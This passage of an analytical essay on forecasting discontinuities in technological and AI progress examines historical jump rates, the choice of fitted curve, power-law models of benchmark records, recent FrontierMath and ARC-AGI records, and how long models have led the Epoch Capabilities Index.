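He estimated a yearly rate from how long the technologies with big jumps took to have their first one. He counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later, and left out printing, whose jump came in the 15th century. The average was 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1% a year for a technology that has a jump at all. When he instead counted from the earliest mention of each technology and included printing, the average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year.

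Sempere then adjusted the figures for AI. He estimated a 30% chance that AI would have a large robust discontinuity at some point and, if so, a chance of about 2% a year. Multiplying these gives 0.6% a year, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary technology. He said the adjustment was not principled and that more thought could change it substantially.

These figures are better than AI Impacts' 32% for estimating how many technologies ever have a big jump, but worse for forecasting a repeat, because Sempere recorded only the time until a technology's first jump. Critics also disputed some of his cases. He counted the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. One critic replied that computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere was thinking of miniaturization, where the MOSFET was eventually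 much better than its rivals, so whether the transistor counts depends on which measure of progress matters.

### The choice of curve

Even with a single measure, whether a jump appears can depend on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, for example, the record cargo capacity of Royal Navy ships rose roughly in a straight line until 1804 and then grew faster. If the later growth was exponential, the ships built between 1637 and 1876 include 11 discontinuities of more than ten years, the largest of which was the Warrior.

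But a hyperbola also fits the data well:

capacity = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative, so the denominator shrinks toward zero and the capacity rises without limit. Relative to this curve, there are no discontinuities of more than ten years, and the Warrior's is nine years instead of 77. The curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 could be at most about nine years early, however big it was.

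The Great Eastern, a passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, is a more extreme case. It had six times the volume of any other ship afloat. The researchers had no long record for civilian ships, so they compared it with the record for navy ships. It was 416 years early on the exponential curve but only 11 years early on the hyperbola, the most that any ship could have been in 1858.

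A ship larger than the Great Eastern by gross tonnage appeared in 1901, after 43 years. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* compared passenger ships by length and found a similar delay of 41 years. Neither curve predicted this. One had ships becoming infinitely large in 1869, and the other implied that a larger ship would take four centuries. For someone forecasting when others will match a feat, the 43-year delay is more useful than the Great Eastern's four-century lead over the old trend.

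AI Impacts assumes that trends are linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and doesn't search for curves that fit better. This is a sensible precaution, since someone who looks long enough can usually find a curve that removes a jump after the fact. But when a trend is accelerating, the wrong choice of curve can produce a series of apparent jumps. Forecasters should therefore choose the curve before they see the new result, and check whether another plausible curve would change the answer.

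The number of jumps found also depends on how the data is divided into periods. AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps in land speed records when it treated them as one linear trend, but four when it treated them as several.

### Two AI trends without a large jump

The investigation included two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labeling competition in 2012, convinced many researchers that deep learning worked. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% of images, while every other entry from 2010 to 2012 mislabeled at least 25%. But AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend, whether AI Impacts measured progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The trend itself is uncertain because it is based on only two earlier years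 of results.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best program on a Swedish ranking list rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 jump equal to four years of progress stood out.

Two trends without a ten-year jump are weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. If 78% of AI trends had such a jump, there would be about a 5% chance that neither of two trends picked at random had one. Both records end before the large language models of the 2020s.

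A ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach in a fast-moving field. If the error rate on a test halves every year, a ten-year jump has to cut errors about a thousandfold at once. Cutting them to a sixteenth would astonish researchers, but if the last record was a year old, the result would be only three years ahead of the trend. Historical rates of 100-year jumps are therefore little help in forecasting record improvements on AI benchmarks, where even a few years' progress at once is extraordinary.

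### GPT-3 and jumps bought with money

Sempere raised his estimate for AI partly because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was "maybe a discontinuity". A critic objected that GPT-3 was a nearly perfect example of continuous progress. OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably as they get bigger, built a much bigger one and got the improvement it expected. On perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, GPT-3 was roughly on trend. If there was a jump, it came from spending, which forecasters can study separately.

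People on the other side pointed out that OpenAI had built a much larger model sooner than they expected. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the largest model a few months earlier, from Microsoft, had 17 billion. Another participant argued that what OpenAI's researchers expected was irrelevant, and that the test should be how far and how soon GPT-3 lowered the perplexity record. A model that is on trend for perplexity might still be a jump in something that matters more, such as writing code. Some of the discontinuities AI Impacts identified came from surges in investment. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.

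The critic accepted that investment can cause jumps but thought one was unlikely in AI. A secret $1 trillion project would have cost 10,000 times as much as the leading AI projects of the time. But the computing used for the largest training runs was growing so fast that such a project would have been just under four years ahead of the trend, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

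Whether to count a jump like GPT-3's depends on the forecast. It belongs in the count if the question is whether a model will beat the old record by an unusual margin, since the source of the improvement doesn't matter. If the question is whether researchers will find a much better method, the forecaster should compare results at the same cost. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented thousands of years of progress at the previous rate in energy per weight, but they were not clearly a jump in energy per dollar.

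AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect value for money to improve more smoothly than performance. In its example, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 meters per second, so manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but guns would cost so much more that value for money would increase little. AI Impacts says it has little evidence for this theory apart from the case of nuclear weapons.

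How large a jump looks also depends on the horizontal axis. In *Continuity Assumptions*, the jump made by the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much smaller against the amount of learning effort than against time. Effort is a better axis for understanding how the programs improved, but anyone forecasting the date of the next jump still has to predict when someone will pay for the effort. Past jumps of this kind are also a poor guide to how often they will recur, because multiplying a small budget by ten is much easier than multiplying a large one.

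### Smooth progress can still be a surprise

Another critic of Sempere's list thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless, because with enough archival research and hindsight, someone can find a measure on which almost any development looks smooth. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve in early 2020, but that didn't help the people and governments they surprised. A few specialists may watch a number rise for years without knowing what it will lead to. The critic suggested asking how sudden the effects were for other large groups and their decision-makers. The Aztecs, for example, experienced European ships as a sudden change, although Europeans had improved them gradually.

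Sempere replied that this did not apply to his list, because he had not been searching for ways to make jumps look smooth. For example, he counted radar as a big discontinuity even though it improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so rapid and because it made German submarines much less effective. If he had mistaken some real jumps for gradual progress, the true number would be higher than the 12 he found, and the true share would be higher than 24%.

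His reply answers the accusation about hindsight, and the radar example shows that he took practical effects into account. But his reply doesn't settle whose surprise should count. AI Impacts measures surprise relative to a trend line, which few people outside a field look at. Its rates can help forecast whether a new result will be far above the trend, but not whether governments or companies will be prepared for it. A resolution criterion that mentions only a "sudden jump" leaves forecasters to guess which of the two they should predict.

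## Record results on machine-learning benchmarks

A new record on an AI benchmark is easier to judge against earlier records on similar tests than against the history of other technologies. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) looks for a pattern in the sizes of successive records that could be used to estimate the size of the next one. Erdil and Sevilla also developed the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule.

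They began with speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because AI benchmarks have short histories (the longest in their data had only 14 successive best results) and use many different metrics. Speedrunners all measure time, and speedrun.com had 25 categories with at least 50 world records each, for a total of 1,731 records. Improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated. The researchers fitted a formula to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the 1,481 improvements that followed. The average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for always predicting no improvement.

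They then applied a similar formula to 435 AI benchmarks with 1,552 record improvements, which they had collected from the website Papers with Code up to November 2021.

### How improvements shrink

Erdil and Sevilla turned each score into an error rate, p, and then into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, cutting errors from 50% to 40% counts the same as cutting them from 5% to 3.4%, because both divide the odds of an error by 1.5. If L(t) is the log-odds of an error for the record numbered t, their formula is

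ln(L(t) − L(t + 1)) = α + β × ln t + ε

The left side is the logarithm of the improvement, so the formula describes how many times larger or smaller one improvement is than another. On the right, α sets the size of the first improvement and β sets how quickly later ones shrink. The last term, ε, is random variation that follows a bell curve.

Each benchmark has its own α, and the formula treats these values as draws from a single bell curve, which statisticians call a *random effect*. The estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records therefore also uses data from all the others. If the first three improvements on a new benchmark are all twice the typical size, the fitted formula predicts that the fourth will be only about 1.3 times the typical size, because three records could easily be large by chance.

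The average α was −1.545 and β was −0.573. A typical first improvement is therefore e^(−1.545), or 0.21 log-odds units, enough to cut errors from 50% to 45%. Each doubling of the record number shrinks the typical improvement by about a third, so the tenth is about 0.06 units. The variance of ε was 1.16, a standard deviation of about 1.08, so many improvements are about three times as large as the typical one, or a third as large. The variance of α was 0.20, so benchmarks differed from each other much less than successive records on the same benchmark did.

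Erdil and Sevilla tested the formula by leaving out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the rest. On a measure that penalizes large misses heavily, the formula's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no change. Its average absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no change. But every test case was an improvement, so predicting no change was bound to be wrong. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3% on the first measure. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from the data which kind of shrinking was right.

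If β were below −1, the improvements would add up to a finite total and scores would level off short of perfection. β was close to that threshold for the speedruns, at −0.93, but well above it for the AI benchmarks. The researchers took this as a sign that benchmarks in 2021 were far from saturated. They still expected progress to slow eventually, because they suspected that most tests include some errors no system can avoid.

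### One record in fifty

*Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Epoch AI's summary of its paper, reports that an improvement more than ten times the size of recent ones happens about once in fifty records.

The rough calculation behind this assumes that the first improvement on a benchmark was 1 log-odds unit and rounds β to −0.5, so that improvements shrink with the square root of the record number. The 55th improvement would then typically be 1/√55, or 0.135 units, and another 1-unit improvement would be 7.4 times that size. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so with the standard deviation rounded to 1, this improvement is two standard deviations above the typical one. A bell curve puts about 2% of cases beyond that point. Erdil and Sevilla checked this against their data and found that about 2% of the formula's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4.

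A factor of ten is a little rarer. Its natural logarithm is 2.3, so with the unrounded standard deviation of 1.08 the chance is 1.6%, or about one record in 61. "Once in fifty" is a fair summary of both calculations.

The chance of a tenfold jump depends heavily on what "recent" means, though. These figures compare an improvement with the typical size at that stage, which a forecaster has to estimate from many records. Tenfold jumps are much more common when the comparison is with the single previous improvement, because that one may have been unusually small. The difference between two random terms has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the chance rises to about 6%, or one record in 16.

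The one-in-fifty figure covers single jumps, and the formula has no term for a *trend break*, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Only a few of the 25 speedrun categories had one, with slow progress suddenly giving way to a long period of faster progress, and none clearly had two. This is the study's most direct evidence on whether such a change happens twice, but it is far too little to give a rate. If four categories had one trend break each and none had a second, the upper 95% bound on the chance of a repeat would be 53%.

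### Records from random attempts

A simpler model of records, with no fitted values, assumes that every attempt is a random draw from the same distribution and that a draw sets a record when it beats all the earlier ones. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that attempt n sets a record is 1/n. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. On average, a thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records and a million produce about 14.4.

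Each new record therefore takes about e (2.7) times as many attempts as the one before. If people make attempts at a constant rate, the gaps between records grow by the same factor. If the first gap lasted one month, the tenth would last almost 700 years.

Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records in speedruns and on AI benchmarks stayed roughly constant or grew slowly. This differed so clearly from the pattern described above that they saw no need for a statistical test.

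Growing effort is one explanation, since records can keep arriving at a steady pace if the number of attempts per month rises exponentially. But a speedrun category with 50 records would have needed about 3 × 10²¹ equal attempts, far more than anyone has made. The economist Charles Jones's model avoids this problem by having researchers search through combinations of ingredients, the number of which doubles with each new ingredient. About 70 speedrunning techniques would give that many combinations.

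Erdil and Sevilla doubt that records work this way. With a free choice of both the distribution and the growth in effort, the theory can fit any series of records, so it doesn't explain much. It seems more likely that the attempts are not equal, since speedrunners copy the route that set the last record and AI developers build on their last system. A record's age is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

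### FrontierMath's first jump

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, six leading AI models tested in 2024 each solved less than 2% of an early version. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 25.2%.

In log-odds of a correct answer, 2% is ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89 and 25.2% is ln(0.252 / 0.748) = −1.09. The improvement was therefore 2.8 units, about 13 times the typical first improvement in the 2021 data. The logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03, which is 2.57 above the average α of −1.545, or 2.4 standard deviations of ε. If the α for FrontierMath is exactly average, the fit gives a 0.8% chance of a first jump at least this large. Allowing for uncertainty about α raises the variance from 1.16 to 1.36 and the chance to 1.4%.

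This calculation treats o3's score as the first improvement and "less than 2%" as exactly 2%. A starting score of 1% would make the jump 3.5 units. The calculation also assumes the two results are comparable, which is doubtful. The early version of the benchmark had 119 problems, while the version used for o3 had 180. OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, ran the o3 test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI's results may differ from Epoch's because of more computing power, better software around the model or a different set of problems. Some of the 2.8 units may therefore have come from the way OpenAI tested o3.

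The example is also famous because the jump was large, which is a selection effect. If 100 new benchmarks each had a 1.4% chance of such a first jump, the chance of at least one would be 75%.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in January 2025, includes a late note on o3's results by its chair, Yoshua Bengio. He took them as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even speed up. One jump is weak evidence for that, because it may be a single good result or the start of a faster trend, and only later records can show which.

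### Records since 2025

In mid-2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath and kept 48 of them private for testing. GPT-5 Pro soon solved six, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this lead as not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro later raised the record to 19%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48, but this gave GPT-5.2 Pro no visible advantage. The model solved 18% of those 28 problems and half of the 20 that Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

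By then, AI models had between them solved 17 of the 48 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the next record was 38%, or 18 problems. Counting every problem that any system has solved can therefore forecast the next record better than the current record alone. In May 2026, Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a system of AI agents, solved 23 problems, although it probably cost more to run than earlier models.

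In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The flawed problems are an example of the unavoidable errors that Erdil and Sevilla suspected. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all models scored higher after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. Scores from before and after the correction therefore belong in separate series.

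Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in an Epoch AI run listed in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

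The ARC Prize Foundation runs another series of tests, ARC-AGI, which measures how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. One of them, ARC-AGI-2, consists of abstract puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of 1,455 teams in a 2025 competition scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 89.2% to 95.8% for the leading models between June and November 2026.

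ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the best AI scored 0.26%, according to Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports a record of 1.5% between those two results. ARC Prize also reported 30.2% in July (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% in September on its standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

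The table shows the size of each step in log-odds. If any smaller records are missing from it, the true steps were smaller still.

| Test | System | Score | Step (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | start |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.48 |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 0.68 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.28 |
| | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 0.43 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | start |
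| | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0.9 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 1.7 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | undefined |
| ARC-AGI-2, from June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | start |
| | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 0.40 |
| | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 0.43 |
| | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup, to September 2026 | Best at launch | 0.26% | start |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.43 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.33 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1.71 |
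| | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1.63 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.36 |

The record on ARC-AGI-3 rose 6.5 units between March and September, more than twice o3's jump on FrontierMath, but it took five steps, the largest of which was 1.7 units. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 from 24% to 89.2% comes to 3.3 units, but it doesn't measure the size of a single record either, because the two scores are months apart and come from different kinds of entrant.

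### Scores that depend on the test setup

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's memory. These features carry the model's private reasoning over from one request to the next and summarize long conversations. With them, the model scored 99.9%.

Comparing the 99.9% score with Opus 5's 30.2% would give a step of 7.7 units instead of 1.4. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI had turned on the same features for GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. That gain of 1.4 units is as large as the step between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup.

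The standard setup has also changed. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize revised the instructions it gives models. It did not retest six earlier models, because of the cost. Some of the 1.3-unit step to 1.5% may come from the new instructions.

Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at one level of reasoning effort and 98.6% at a higher one, a difference of 2.7 units. On Tier 4, it missed one of 41 problems, for a score of 97.6%. If it had missed two, the step from Claude Fable 5 would have been 1.0 units instead of 1.7. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the formula cannot measure a step to 100%.

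### Does the one-in-fifty rate still hold?

None of the steps in the table is close to ten times the size of the one before. The largest ratio is about three, for Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3. But there are only ten such comparisons, leaving out the perfect score. If one record in fifty were a tenfold jump, ten records would contain none about 82% of the time. If the rate were one in four, they would still contain none 6% of the time. The recent records are consistent with Erdil and Sevilla's rate, but there are too few of them to test it well.

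The 2021 fit is poor at predicting the typical size of a step. It predicts that the second to fifth improvements on a new benchmark will be between 0.14 and 0.08 units. On ARC-AGI-3 they were between 1.3 and 1.7, which is 9 to 17 times as large. Under the original fit, each of these four consecutive steps had roughly a 1% to 3% chance. Even if adjusted for the first four steps, the formula would have predicted a fifth of about 0.2 units and given a step as large as GPT-6 Astra's 1.4 units about a 5% chance. Expecting the fifth step to match the fourth would have produced a much closer forecast of 1.6 units. The steps on the first version of Tier 4 were also two to five times as large as the fit predicts.

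Faster progress is probably part of the reason, but the two sets of benchmarks also differ in other ways. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath wanted tests that existing AI would fail, so scores started near zero, where a gain of a few percentage points is a large change in log-odds. Epoch AI and ARC Prize also mostly test major new models, which merges several small improvements into one large one. Papers with Code collected results from research papers, many of which improved a record only slightly.

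It seems best to keep one in fifty as the starting estimate of how often a record improves on the last by far more than is typical, and to judge what is typical from current records on similar tests. By this standard, o3's jump was exceptional in 2024, but a 2.8-unit jump on ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2026 would have been less than twice the size of the one before it.

Several steps of ordinary size can add up to a result that forecasters thought unlikely. In *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, traders at one point gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026, and thought 60% to 70% the most likely range. Starting from GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%, reaching 90% required a gain of 3.0 units, or six or seven steps of the size that Tier 4 was already seeing. Correcting flawed problems then raised scores further, and the market's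 rules allowed an updated version of the benchmark to count. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September, though no single step was as large as o3's.

The frequency of records matters as much as their size. If each record has a 2% chance of being a tenfold jump, a benchmark that gets ten records a year, about the rate on ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026, has an 18% chance of at least one such jump in a year. For 20 such benchmarks, the chance of at least one jump would be 98% if their records were independent, but the true figure is lower because one new model often sets records on several tests at once.

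## How long one model stays the best

A model that sets a record by a wide margin may still lose it within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, which runs the index, published these figures in July 2026 and found that no later model had led for even 100 days.

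Epoch counts a model as the leader if it scores higher than every earlier model, by any margin. The lead lasts from the model's release date until the release of the next model that scores higher. Epoch uses its current scores to identify past leaders, so the list can change when it recalculates the scores.

### How the index combines benchmarks

Different models have results on different benchmarks, so a simple average would favor models tested on easy ones. The index avoids this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

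1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI but only 59% on WeirdML, because ARC-AGI has the larger α.

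C is the model's ECI score. Epoch estimates all of these numbers together from the benchmark results. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval.

### Leads that depend on a fraction of a point

Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run as the best model by a very small margin. In the scores Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude 3 Opus had 126.5 points and GPT-4 had 126.2, with intervals several points wide on both sides. If a new leader's whole interval had to be above GPT-4's, GPT-4 would have led for 548 days, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

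The lead could also have been shorter. GPT-4 Turbo, which Epoch dates to January 25, 2024, was 0.2 points behind GPT-4. Epoch has since changed its statistical method, and Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* now gives GPT-4 a score of 122. Scores for stronger models moved by about one point on average. If GPT-4 Turbo's score moved by no more than that, it is now ahead of GPT-4, and GPT-4's lead shrinks to 317 days, which is still about three times as long as any later lead.

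Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have traded the lead more than once. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch scored Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in the data for Epoch's July report, and Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 in the September data. If GPT-5.5 Pro had stayed ahead, it would have led for about 131 days, the longest lead since GPT-4's. A forecasting question about record leads therefore has to specify which version of the scores counts.

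The new method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 99% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Perfect scores are a problem for this method, as they are for log-odds, so Epoch lowers a score of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cutoff affects the results.

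### Every leader since GPT-4

The dates in the next table come from Epoch's September data for models up to Claude Fable 5, and from test reports by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, for the following two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, so Fable 5.1 probably led for two days before Astra appeared. Bogaart and her colleagues date Claude Fable 5.2's record to November 9.

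| Model | Company | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 14, 2023 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Feb 29, 2024 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | Apr 9, 2024 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Jun 20, 2024 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Sep 12, 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Dec 17, 2024 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Mar 31, 2025 | 16 |
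| o3 | OpenAI | Apr 16, 2025 | 55 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | Jun 10, 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Oct 7, 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Nov 18, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | Dec 11, 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | Feb 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Mar 5, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Apr 23, 2026 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Jun 9, 2026 | 84 |
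| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Sep 1, 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Sep 3, 2026 | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Nov 9, 2026 | 26 by Dec 5, unfinished |

The 19 finished leads after GPT-4's lasted 52 days on average, with a median of 49. Epoch's July report listed o1's lead as 98 days instead of 104 because it used an earlier date for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The last row assumes that Fable 5.2 is still ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the index.

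### Counting a lead that hasn't ended

Leaving out the current lead would make leads look too short, because a long lead is more likely than a short one to be in progress on the day of the count. On February 1, 2024, for example, a list of finished leads would have left out GPT-4's, which had already lasted 324 days. Treating Fable 5.2's lead as finished after 26 days would have the same effect. The usual solution is to add the 26 days to the total time observed without adding a change of leader.

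### Two estimates of a repeat

The simplest estimate assumes that leads are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of their lengths is equally likely. The next lead after n others then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the longest so far. With 20 finished leads, that is 1/21, or 4.8%. The estimate doesn't depend on how long the record is, so it would be the same if GPT-4 had led for only 105 days.

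A second estimate uses the lengths. It assumes that leads end at a constant rate, so a model that has led for six months is no more likely to lose its lead tomorrow than a model that came out today. If n past leads total S days, the chance that the next one lasts at least L days is

(S / (S + L))^n

This is the gamma–Poisson formula with changes of leader as the events and no imaginary data. The 20 finished leads total 1,336 days, and the current lead brings S to 1,362. The chance that the next lead lasts at least 352 days is therefore (1362/1714)^20, or 1.0%.

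The two estimates differ more in forecasts that cover several leads. There have been about seven leads a year since GPT-4's lead ended. If leads are exchangeable, the chance that at least one of the next seven sets a record is 7/27, or 26%. If the rate is constant, the chance is at most 7%.

### Adjusting for era

If leads were exchangeable, the first of 20 would be the longest only 5% of the time. That alone is weak evidence that something changed, but there is plenty of other evidence. GPT-4 was the best of only five models that Epoch AI tracked at its release, while Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* counts 151 tracked models by December 2025. During GPT-4's lead, the best model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Instant, was five points behind. In the first three days of September 2026, four companies released major models: Claude Fable 5.1, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and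 GPT-6 Astra, all covered in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the reports listed with it.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the record to GPT-4 being exceptional for its time and to much fiercer competition since. Both explanations are probably true, and faster progress is a third. The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six points a year for the earlier kind of model. A five-point gap that once took ten months to close would now take about four.

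Fable 5.2 started ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 174 points to 169. At the current trend, its lead would last about 130 days, which is longer than any since GPT-4's but well short of a year. To lead for 352 days at this pace, a model would need to start 13 or 14 points ahead. The biggest step between successive leaders in Epoch's September data was 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini.

A forecaster can adjust for era by leaving out GPT-4's lead. Together with the current lead, the other 19 total 1,010 days, which lowers the chance that the next lead lasts 352 days from 1.0% to 0.34%. Using only the six finished leads that began in 2026, which total 303 days, raises the chance to 1.0%. It rises because six leads leave much more doubt about the true rate, not because leads got longer in 2026. If the rate were known to be exactly six changes in 303 days, the chance would be only 0.09%.

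The constant-rate assumption probably makes these estimates too high. With an average lead of 52 days, it implies that half of leads would be shorter than 36 days, but only five of the 19 were. Real leads vary less in length than the assumption implies, perhaps because companies release models on fairly regular schedules, and this makes very long leads less likely.

Exchangeability doesn't help if we use only the recent leads, because it can only give the chance that the next lead will outlast the longest of them. For the 19 leads after GPT-4's, the longest of which was 104 days, that chance is 1/20.

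Fable 5.2 has already led for 26 days, so its chance of leading for as long as GPT-4 did is slightly higher than that of a model that has just taken the lead. Based on leads since 2024, the chance is 0.5%. Fable 5.2 would have to stay in front until October 27, 2027.

### A second index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses a different set of tests from the ECI and had different leaders. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 66 on it, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which had taken the lead on the ECI. On October 28, Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was its new number one. By November 17, Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon third, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If Fable 5.2 took first place on its release date, Carbon led for 12 days.

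On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra kept the lead throughout October. The two indexes therefore had different leaders for most of the autumn, but no leader on either index lasted anywhere near a year. The best model also depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable 5.1 remained ahead of it in software engineering, 167 points to 164.

### What could bring long leads back

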